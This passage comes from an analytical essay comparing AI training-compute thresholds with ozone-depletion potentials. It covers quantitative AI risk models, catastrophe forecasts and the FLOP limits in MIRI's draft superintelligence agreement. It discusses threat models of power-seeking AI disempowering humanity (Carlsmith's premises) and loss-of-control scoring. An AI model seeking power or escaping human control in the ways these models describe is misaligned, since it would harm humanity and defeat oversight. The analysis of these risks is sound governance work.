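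People also react to the measurements. Zhang and colleagues mention that trials showing notable uplift from Claude Opus 4 contributed to Anthropic's decision to release it with stricter protections. If the most capable models always get the strongest protections, the record may show little connection between capability and harm, even though capability is the reason for the protections. Similarly, when doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, someone who looks only at the death rates might conclude that the drug is useless.

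Van der Geest expects some developers to design models that stay just below a legal threshold, and criminals can switch to whichever model has the weakest filters. Regulating training compute can therefore change how it relates to harm. CFC manufacturers could cheat too, but that didn't change how much ozone a tonne of CFC-11 destroys.

### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these pathways lead to. Chin's definition requires something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and the Binance theft fell far short of that. People draw opposite conclusions from this record.

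Some hold that we can learn almost nothing about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe from past incidents, because an event that has never happened has no frequency to measure. Insurers can price the risk of house fires because thousands happen every year. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) drew on an international database of AI incidents up to August 2026, and still concluded that the likelihood of catastrophic risks, and the conditions that would trigger them, remain uncertain.

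Many smaller things must happen before a catastrophe, and some of them have measurable frequencies. Researchers can count blocked requests, failed attacks and breakdowns in monitoring, just as engineers count faulty valves without waiting for a reactor to melt down. This works less well for the later steps than for the early ones, because attacks, unlike valve faults, are aimed at a system's weakest point.

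Others treat the absence of harm as evidence of low risk. Criminals and governments quickly adopted AI for hacking. If models also made it easy to build biological weapons, one might expect some failed attempts, arrests or small attacks by now. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey gave this kind of evidence some weight. After learning that models had not significantly helped novices in the laboratory, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

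However, the period without a known attack is short. Developers only began to treat their models as possibly able to help novices with biological weapons in 2025, and they added safeguards at the same time, so the period doesn't show what would happen without safeguards. Some failed attempts may be secret, and the public knows about the five cases of risky research only because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found.

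Two years without an AI catastrophe barely help distinguish an annual risk of 10 percent from one of 0.1 percent. The probability of two such years is 81 percent at the higher risk and 99.8 percent at the lower. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely should now put about 55 percent on the lower one. The same record is much stronger evidence against very high estimates. If the annual risk were 90 percent, the probability of two years without a catastrophe would be only 1 percent.

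The wait is much longer for rarer events. If AI doubled the yearly chance of a large outbreak from 0.3 to 0.6 percent, the probability of fifty years without one would fall from 86 to 74 percent. Such a period would be likely either way, so it would do little to show whether AI had doubled the risk.

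## Attempts to calculate the risk from end to end

Engineers who build reactors and spacecraft have to estimate how likely an accident is before one happens. They split the accident into steps, estimate a probability for each, and combine the results. Since 2021 several researchers have tried this for AI. Most of their risk models start from what an AI system can do, and one group starts from all the computing capacity an AI developer owns. None uses the compute spent training a particular AI model as an input, although that is what the laws count.

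### Flowcharts and fault trees

Chin's flowcharts, which give no probabilities, are the simplest of these models. Each runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the biological flowchart, a developer releases an AI tool for designing biological agents, and an attacker uses it to design, produce and release such an agent. The chart helps a government see where it could step in, for example by limiting the tool or preparing for a pandemic.

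Computation itself does damage in only one of the six charts, the one on the environment, where data centres use more energy and emit more carbon. In this case, one can convert operations into pollution. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations per second and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. A training run of 10^25 operations then needs 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 4.2 gigawatt-hours. On a grid that emits 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigawatt-hour, that makes roughly 1,700 tonnes. One could check the energy figure with an electricity meter. Chin's historical precedent for this pathway is CFCs and the Montreal Protocol.

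For the other risks, researchers have borrowed methods from nuclear safety. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to possible causes. An event tree starts from a single failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or doesn't. If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the reactor loses its cooling about once in 100,000 years.

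The 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small leak and operator errors, both of which the study had ranked among the more important dangers. That ranking has proved more accurate than the probability. Five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage since the study, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about five times the study's rate, though the study covered only American designs. Three of the five were at Fukushima, where one tsunami knocked out most of the backup power. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gives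 far too low a probability when a single cause can disable several of them at once.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) builds on this tradition, which also has roots in the Apollo programme. As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, an assessor works through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor traces paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the system, then places each risk in a band of likelihood and severity and writes down the assumptions. This should make it harder to overlook a whole type of danger. But an AI assessor mostly has to judge which band a risk belongs in, whereas reactor engineers have failure records for pumps and valves.

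### A ransomware model in numbers

SaferAI, a nonprofit in Paris, has published some of the most detailed figures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attacks per attacker per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does.

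One of the nine covers ransomware attacks on companies with roughly 75 to 250 employees. The attackers copy a company's files, encrypt the originals and demand money. These are the inputs for a world where AI gives attackers no real help:

| Input | Best estimate | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | Partly from police and industry data, partly assumed |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | A judgement between three rough calculations |
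| Chance of success | 6.4 percent | Nine probabilities, mostly expert judgement |
| Ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | Industry data, with some extrapolation |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | A survey of companies |

To estimate the number of groups, the researchers started with about 700 gangs and individuals who carry out such attacks, a figure they extrapolated from the 193 who had worked with LockBit, a large ransomware operation. They assumed that 200 of these were organised groups of about ten people and that 40 percent of those groups went after companies of this size. They then narrowed the total to about ten groups, using published figures for the share that both steal and encrypt data (40 percent) and the share that break in through a software flaw (29 percent).

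The number of attacks is even less certain. An estimate based on working hours gave 150 a year, one based on past successes gave 350, and one based on how often a gang needs a payout to stay motivated gave 400. The researchers settled on 200. The last two estimates use an assumed success rate of about 10 percent, so an error in that rate would also affect the estimated number of attacks.

To succeed, an attacker must complete nine steps, from getting in to encrypting the files:

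0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.064

The 0.5 is the chance of running malicious code without being stopped. The researchers had found figures on how many companies use detection software, but none on how often it stops a skilled gang, so they assumed 50 percent, with a range from 20 to 90. The expected damage for the whole scenario is then:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

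As a check, they scaled the implied ransom income up to all such criminals and got $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million the analytics firm Chainalysis reported for 2024.

Every figure for the effect of AI is a judgement. The model represents AI capability as the hardest task a system can solve on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each input would change at different levels of capability, but only for the ransomware scenario, because the process takes weeks. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. The link between benchmark and crime is sometimes very weak. For example, the model uses Cybench to estimate how AI changes ransom negotiations, on the grounds that the benchmark includes cryptography and better encryption might strengthen the criminals' position.

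The simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario too. With the AI of late 2025, their 5th percentile for yearly damage was $8.8 million and their 95th was $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range. The most likely value was $103 million. This is almost the same as the baseline, but the two figures were calculated differently, so the match doesn't mean AI makes no difference. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than tenfold. One gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

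Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They argue that publishing them is still worthwhile because critics can point to the input they disagree with. That is an advantage over a label like "very low". But ransomware is a common crime, documented in surveys, court cases and payment records. Models of an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover would have far less data to draw on.

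### Newer models, and where compute comes in

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied similar arithmetic to all cybercrime. They started from an external estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided this cost among ten types of attack. They then estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the total. Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts.

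The $500 billion figure comes from surveys and security spending. Anterola and colleagues chose their own values for the split between attack types and for the effect of AI, and they describe these values as illustrative. About 73 percent of the added harm comes from phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware because of how they divided the total. They also assume that AI does not help defenders. When they tried the same calculation for biological weapons, they listed six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and concluded that the evidence was too limited to calculate the harm.

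This work does involve compute, but for inference rather than training. Success on the simulated attack rises steadily as a model processes more tokens, so Anterola and colleagues fix the budget at 100 million tokens per attempt. Otherwise, the same model could pass or fail depending on how many tokens the tester allowed.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies scores for several kinds of behaviour into one number. In simulated scenarios, that number had a correlation of 0.57 with what went wrong. It is useful for comparing AI models, but it isn't a probability, so multiplying it by a number of deaths wouldn't give the expected deaths.

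The economist Li Gan has come closest to a chain from compute to catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. A developer's total computing capacity doubles every six months, and the developer divides it between customers, capability research and safety research. Three relationships link this to disaster:

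Speed of progress = research productivity × √(compute spent on capability research)

Monthly hazard = (danger from current capability + danger from the speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards

The speed of progress grows with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute makes progress twice as fast. At full speed the whole period takes 18 months, H is about 1.39, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

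But the 75 percent is an input. Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and scaled the hazard to match. A related paper from October, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), fits its hazard to the same figure. Starting from 25 percent instead lowers H to 0.29, which makes each month nearly five times less dangerous with the same compute. The policy implications change too. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, an agreement between two rival countries to pause AI development can hold from about month 6 to month 10 of the pause if the starting figure is 75 percent. At 25 percent it can hold only for the first few days, because each country has less to gain from cooperating. Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The model is a good tool for working out what follows from a given level of danger, but not for estimating that level.

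Adding training compute to the SaferAI model would require an equation that predicts hacking scores from FLOP. The regression by Mertens and colleagues predicts scores on academic questions, and even there it leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. One of the two hacking scores, Cybench, is also close to its maximum. The best models now solve about 93 percent of it, according to Anterola and colleagues.

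### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known early attempt to calculate the whole risk in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He divided the question into a series of premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
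|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65 percent |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80 percent |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40 percent |
| Some of these systems seek power in harmful ways | 65 percent |
| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40 percent |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent |

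0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. He had tried lower and higher values for the premises, which gave totals from about 0.1 to 40 percent. His reviewers differed even more, with the philosopher David Thorstad's figures coming to 0.00002 percent and those of Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to more than 77 percent.

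Soares objected to the method too. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky think that people who break an event into many stages nearly always end up with too low a number, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50 percent. People also avoid probabilities as high as 98 percent, which lowers the result further. Six premises at 80 percent each multiply to 26 percent, but at 98 percent each they multiply to 89 percent.

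The multiplication itself is sound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the steps don't have to be independent, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People find this hard to imagine, however. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, so its total leaves out the others. Carlsmith acknowledged the danger of bias in the original report. The objection is a good reason to distrust his 5 percent, but it doesn't support any particular higher number. Leaving out steps where people would probably intervene could also make a risk look too large.

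### How the errors multiply

Suppose a chain has five links and each is known to within a factor of three either way. A link estimated at 0.1 could then really be anything from about 0.03 to 0.3. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so five of them together are √5 times as large as one, not five times:

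3^√5 ≈ 12

If all five are wrong in the same direction, nothing cancels:

3^5 = 243

Real errors probably fall somewhere in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of links, the exponent is √15 and the combined factor is about 70. This is what happens to an estimate of 1 percent:

| Errors in the five links | Combined factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | 0.08 to 12 percent |
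| Half correlated | 70 | 0.014 to 70 percent |
| All in the same direction | 243 | 0.004 percent to certainty |

Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume their inputs are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so an expert who underestimates one ability is likely to underestimate the other. Estimating every correlation isn't practical, since a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues partly address the problem by taking all the inputs in each run of their simulation from the same expert, so that an optimist's figures aren't mixed with a pessimist's.

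For comparison, the 200-fold range in their ransomware model extends a factor of about 14 above and below its geometric midpoint, and the range between Carlsmith's low and high totals extends a factor of 20. Neither calculation includes the step from training compute to capability.

ODPs are far more precise. In the comparison of treaty values with later estimates, CFC-115 differed most, by a factor of 2.1, and most gases were within a factor of 1.6. To estimate the result of a five-link chain to within a factor of 1.5, researchers would have to know each link to within about 20 percent, even if the errors were independent. The best trial of laboratory uplift was far less precise than that.

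Another advantage of ODPs is that they are ratios, so shared errors cancel. Some of this advantage may carry over to AI. If two AI models would face the same attackers and the same defences, a mistake about the number of attackers has little effect on which model looks more dangerous. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about safeguards. Two risk models can give very different estimates of the yearly damage and still give the same answer about which safeguard is worth more. A comparison like this could help a regulator decide which AI model to inspect first, but not whether either is safe enough to release.

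### The dispute over catastrophe probabilities

Many people skip the intermediate steps and ask experts to estimate the final risk directly. In a survey described in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the median answer from 1,321 AI researchers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Language models given the same question mostly answered close to 10 percent. Their agreement is weak evidence, because they learned from much of the same text, and more expensive models gave higher answers than cheaper ones.

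Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They begin by arguing that a government should restrict what people may do only for reasons those people could accept, and that one expert's hunch isn't enough. Defenders of estimates can answer that governments often have to act on disputed judgements, such as how much vaccine to stockpile. Leaving AI unregulated also exposes people to a risk they may not accept. This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it makes the quality of the estimate more important.

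One way to justify a probability is with a record of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI catastrophe has no such record, and that past extinctions and earlier technologies are too different to stand in for one. Defenders of risk estimates can point to smaller incidents, but these mostly help estimate the early links in the chain from training compute to catastrophe.

Another way to calculate a risk is from a theory of how the harm comes about. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from orbits, even for an asteroid larger than any that people have seen hit the Earth. ODPs are also based on such a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody has an equivalent theory for AI, and the models of 2025 and 2026 support their claim. The SaferAI model relies on judgement to estimate every effect of AI, and Gan's model starts by assuming the probability.

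That leaves personal judgement, which the essay describes as feelings expressed as numbers. Defenders of these estimates reply that some forecasters have good records on questions about politics and economics, and that a careful guess from them is better than a careless one. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that a probability states a belief more clearly than a word like "unlikely", and that people who refuse to give one still act as if they had one.

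Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on very rare events. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 different disasters a 1 percent chance each, and the true chance is 0.1 percent. The probability that none of them happens is 90 percent, but it would still be 37 percent if the forecaster were right. It would take many hundreds of such questions to detect a tenfold error.

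In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. For example, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so, but this tests how well they predict AI's capabilities rather than the consequences of those capabilities.

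On the evidence so far, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no single probability deserves much weight, but the estimates can still be useful. If a precaution is worth its cost whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, a government doesn't need to know which figure is correct. The exact figure matters most when a rule depends on it.

### Why risk thresholds are hard to apply

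A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. In aircraft design, for example, a failure that would destroy the plane should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Designers can test parts, and airlines fly enough hours to reveal when an estimated failure rate is badly wrong.

Suppose a law prohibited any AI model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths, and a developer calculated a risk of 1 in 50,000 for its model. With an error factor of 12, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 600,000 to about 1 in 4,200, so nobody could tell whether the model complied. To be confident, the regulator would have to require an estimate below 1 in 120,000, or below 1 in 2.4 million if the errors were all in the same direction. The developer, who knows most about the model, would also have a strong reason to choose inputs that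 lower the estimate.

Even if the inputs are fair, the total may be only a lower bound, because a risk model covers only the scenarios its builders chose, as Jackson and colleagues warn. A lower bound is good enough for comparing safeguards, but a safety limit needs an upper bound, and the total can't include attacks that no one has thought of.

A wide error range matters less when the estimate is far from the limit. Anterola and colleagues compare their $67.9 billion estimate with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53. The estimated damage from public access to the model exceeds $1 billion even when they start from their lowest estimate of global cybercrime. If access is limited to vetted users, whether the damage exceeds $1 billion depends on how well the vetting works, which they had to assume. The comparison is also loose, because the California figure applies to a single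 incident and theirs is the total for a year of mostly small crimes.

For these reasons, Anterola and colleagues follow Leonie Koessler and colleagues (2024), who recommended using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds rather than to decide directly whether to release a model. They propose stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the simulated network attack at all. Two models released in April 2026 had done so, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI's rules required extra protection for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. The proposed trigger would have covered both models, and it does not depend on the $67.9 billion figure being correct.

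## What caps, quotas and weights lose without a harm model

Governments use ODPs to trade one gas for another, add up the output of different countries, choose limits, check whether the limits work and correct them when they are wrong. Each task relies on some part of the measured chain from gas to ozone loss. Governments could use a count of training operations for only parts of this work.

### Trading one gas for another

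Within each group of gases, a country can cut whichever gas is cheapest to give up. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) also contains a conversion between groups. From 1996, a developed country's yearly consumption of HCFCs could not exceed its HCFC consumption in 1989 plus 2.8 percent of its CFC consumption in that year, all in ODP-weighted tonnes. For a country that consumed 10,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 200 of HCFCs in 1989, the limit was:

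(0.028 × 10,000) + 200 = 480 weighted tonnes

HCFC-22 has a treaty ODP of 0.055, so the country could use about 8,700 tonnes of it.

Such trades can increase ozone loss, but scientists can calculate by how much. The treaty gives CFC-114 and CFC-12 the same weight, 1.0, so a country could make 100 tonnes less of CFC-114 and 100 tonnes more of CFC-12. By the 2022 estimates, 100 tonnes of CFC-114 destroy as much ozone as 53 tonnes of CFC-11, while 100 tonnes of CFC-12 destroy as much as 75 tonnes of CFC-11. The added CFC-12 would therefore destroy about 40 percent more ozone than the CFC-114 it replaced.

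Suppose a treaty gave each AI developer a yearly quota of 10^25 operations, and a company wanted to cancel a translation model and train a model on virus genomes instead. If every operation counts the same, the company can swap them one for one. If the treaty used the 2023 American order's rate for biological data, the new model could use only a thousandth as much compute. To calculate the right rate, researchers would need to know how much each training run adds to the chance of a pandemic, and nobody has measured that for either kind of model.

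The two models might also contribute to different harms. The ozone treaty gives HCFC-22 two weights, an ODP of 0.055 and a global warming potential of 1,810, which compares its warming effect with that of the same mass of carbon dioxide. Governments use the ODP for the limits on HCFCs and the warming potential to help set the limits on HFCs, and they don't add ozone loss to warming. A model that could help with both cyberattacks and biological weapons would also need at least two weights.

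Two draft AI treaties include a conversion rule for computation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) uses 16-bit operations as its standard and counts each more precise operation as more than one. These rules compare amounts of computation, not the danger of the resulting models. Neither draft lets developers trade one training run for another, so the lack of a harm-based exchange rate is a problem for a future quota system rather than for these proposals.

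### Adding up tonnes and operations

The current ozone treaty lets any country transfer part of its production allowance to another, as long as their combined production stays within their combined limit. If two countries may each make 1,000 weighted tonnes, one can make 700 and the other 1,300. This works because a tonne of a long-lived gas does the same damage whichever country releases it.

Training runs don't add up this way. Two models trained with 10^25 operations each use the same total compute as one trained with 2 × 10^25. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, doubling a model's training compute multiplies its odds of a right answer by about 1.27. If the smaller models each scored 50 percent, the larger one would score about 56 percent.

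One large model and two smaller ones can use the same total training compute, here 2 × 10^25 operations, but which case is more dangerous depends on the harm. If only the larger model can design a new pathogen, the two smaller ones may pose none of that risk, even together. But if the main worry is theft, two models in different companies may be worse than one. If each company has an independent 5 percent chance per year of losing its model to thieves, the chance that at least one of the two is stolen is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10 percent.

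Adding up training operations makes more sense within a single model than across models, because later training builds on earlier training. A company's total computing capacity also matters, because it affects how fast the company can do research and how many copies of a model it can run at once. A quota on chips could limit both research speed and the number of copies, but it would control computing capacity rather than a model's training compute.

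### Choosing a limit

For a single gas, anyone can calculate a limit on emissions from a target for the atmosphere. Under constant emissions, the amount in the air settles at a year's emissions times the gas's lifetime, which is 52 years for CFC-11. About 23,000 tonnes of CFC-11 raise the global concentration by one part per trillion. For the concentration to settle at 100 parts per trillion, less than half the 2020 level, the world could emit:

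(100 / 52) × 23,000 ≈ 44,000 tonnes a year

The first limits in the Montreal Protocol were negotiated, not derived from such a calculation. The 50 percent cut in CFCs was a compromise between governments that wanted to eliminate nearly all of them and governments that wanted little more than a freeze. But scientists could soon calculate that the cut was too weak. In 1990 Michael Prather and Robert Watson reported in *Stratospheric ozone depletion and future levels of atmospheric chlorine and bromine* that by the end of the 21st century both elements might return to their levels before the ozone hole, but only under stricter rules than those then proposed.

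Chlorine was at roughly 2 parts per billion when the ozone hole appeared in the late 1970s, which gave negotiators a natural target. *Future Cl-Br Loading and Ozone Depletion*, a chapter of the 1991 assessment, compared ways of phasing out the gases by how high chlorine would peak and when it would fall back below 3 and then 2 parts per billion. This let governments see what they would gain from a faster phase-out.

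AI negotiators have no such target. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals whose lowest thresholds run from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range. Some of this range reflects different legal duties, since a threshold for an audit can reasonably be lower than one for a ban. But proposed bans differ too. Miotti would prohibit models above 10^24 operations, while another draft in the review would unconditionally ban those above 2.5 × 10^25. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which questioned 166 experts, says it is unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

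### The limits in the draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written one of the most detailed proposals. They want to postpone artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, inspect large training runs and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Their November 2025 draft contains three limits on training.

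| Limit (FLOP) | Rule | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban on larger training runs | Below the level at which they expect danger with the algorithms of 2025, with some margin for better ones |
| 10^23 | Ban on larger runs that train existing models further | People can't recall models already released for download, but governments can prevent large modifications |
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring of runs between this level and 10^24 | Hobbyists won't exceed it by accident, and models of this size have seemed harmless so far |

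The lowest limit is also based partly on the hardware. The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. These chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and, by MIRI's calculation, 730 days to perform 10^24. Someone trying to break the ban with them would have to run them for a long time and might be caught.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that waiting for test results could be too late, because people may be unable to contain a dangerous model once it exists. This is a strong argument for a limit that applies before training, but it doesn't help decide where to set it. MIRI says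 "nobody knows" how high would be too high.

The argument for 10^24 is mostly a comparison with existing models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and Scher and colleagues did not consider models trained with that much compute dangerous in the sense that concerned them. If they are right, a model trained on the same data and with the same methods but less compute is probably safe too. This kind of evidence can show that a limit is low enough, but not that a higher one would be too high. Chemists can predict how doubling an emissions limit would affect the ozone layer, but nobody can make a similar prediction about raising this ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^25.

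MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. If the possible loss is human extinction, that is a reasonable argument for a low limit. But it applies to any limit that still leaves some risk of extinction, so by itself it would favour 10^23 over 10^24, and 10^22 over both. MIRI stops at 10^24 because a lower limit would sacrifice more of AI's benefits. Weighing those benefits against the danger requires judgement, and people who think extinction is less likely will weigh them differently.

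The margin also shrinks with time. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and adds that recent data suggest a faster rate. At the threefold rate, 10^24 operations would be enough after one year to train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3. After two years, they would produce what had previously required 9 × 10^24 operations, more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after publication.

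The draft deals with this by restricting research into better algorithms. Above 10^22 operations, developers could use only methods on an approved list. MIRI thinks that if such restrictions stopped improvements in algorithms and data, solid predictions from scaling laws might be possible. The agreement would thus be meant to keep FLOP counts roughly comparable from one year to the next. The ozone treaty requires much less. Chemists have remained free to study chlorine, and their discoveries don't make existing CFCs more destructive.

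### Checking whether the limit works

The 1991 assessment projected that chlorine would peak at about 4.1 parts per billion in the late 1990s. WMO (1998) reported that chlorine in the lower atmosphere had peaked between mid-1992 and mid-1994, at 3.7 parts per billion. The decline since then was mainly due to lower emissions of methyl chloroform, a solvent that lasts only about five years in the air. Bromine was still rising. Because scientists could measure each gas separately, they could see which controls were already working and which gases still needed attention.

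Inspectors could check whether developers were obeying a compute limit, but not whether the limit was preventing a catastrophe. If ten years passed without one, supporters would credit the limit and opponents would argue that the danger had never existed.

This makes it hard to decide when to relax the limit. Finke compared seven options, including a fixed expiry date, a period without AI incidents and progress in safety research, and rated none of them high for both accuracy and verifiability. Progress in safety research came closest, but experts don't agree on how much would be enough. A period without incidents is easier to verify, but incidents involving permitted models reveal little about the danger of larger ones. Someone who wanted to keep the limit might also cause incidents on purpose.

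Scher and colleagues plan one useful check. Their coalition would evaluate models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to see whether models below the ban were becoming more capable despite the research restrictions. If so, governments could lower the limits. The evaluations would measure how capable a model can be at a given amount of compute, but people would still have to judge how dangerous the new capability was.

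### Changing the number and settling disputes

Governments receive proposals to adjust ODPs or limits under the ozone treaty at least six months before the meeting that decides on them. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can bind every country, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting.

The Parties made both kinds of change in December 1995. According to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, they cut the ODP of methyl bromide, a fumigant, from 0.7 to 0.6. They also lowered the share of past CFC use in the HCFC limit from 3.1 to 2.8 percent. The new ODP did not change how many tonnes of methyl bromide a country could use. The gas is the only one in its group and its limits are percentages of past use, so a lower weight reduces the limit and the use counted against it equally. The HCFC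 change, by contrast, lowered the limit for the country in the earlier example by 30 weighted tonnes a year, or about 545 tonnes of HCFC-22.

Many HCFCs come in several molecular forms, and where chemists have only estimated the ODPs, the treaty gives a range and tells countries to use the highest value. For HCFC-235, the range is 0.03 to 0.52. A manufacturer that thinks 0.52 is too high can measure how its version of the gas reacts and absorbs light, and present the results to the assessment panel. Good evidence doesn't guarantee a correction, as the outdated CFC weights show, but governments know what evidence would count.

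The AI drafts allow faster changes. Miotti calls the thresholds "imperfect proxies" and proposes that governments review them at least once a year. Under the superintelligence agreement, the head of the coalition's technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

Updating a compute threshold quickly is useful only if governments have a way to choose the new number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests using broad capability tests. Suppose one developer needed 10^25 operations to reach a certain score last year, and another reaches it with 2.5 × 10^24 this year. The threshold could then fall to a quarter of its old value, with an extra margin because the tests are imprecise.

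This would give governments a sensible way to settle arguments about algorithmic progress. It would keep the permitted capability roughly constant but wouldn't show whether that capability was safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't think tests can show that either, because a test for known dangers can miss unknown ones.

Scher and colleagues say that numerical limits prevent arguments over vague wording, and cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The United States still accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap in the 1980s, partly because American scientists were unsure how strongly the rock at the Soviet test site transmitted the shock of an explosion. In 1988 scientists from the two countries measured explosions at each other's sites, which helped resolve the dispute.

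Better measurements could help there because the dispute was about the size of the explosions. Inspectors could also settle whether a company had used more than 10^24 operations. But if one government thinks that 10^25 operations are safe and another thinks that 10^23 are dangerous, they can't find out which of them is right by counting operations.

### Would a relative index be enough?

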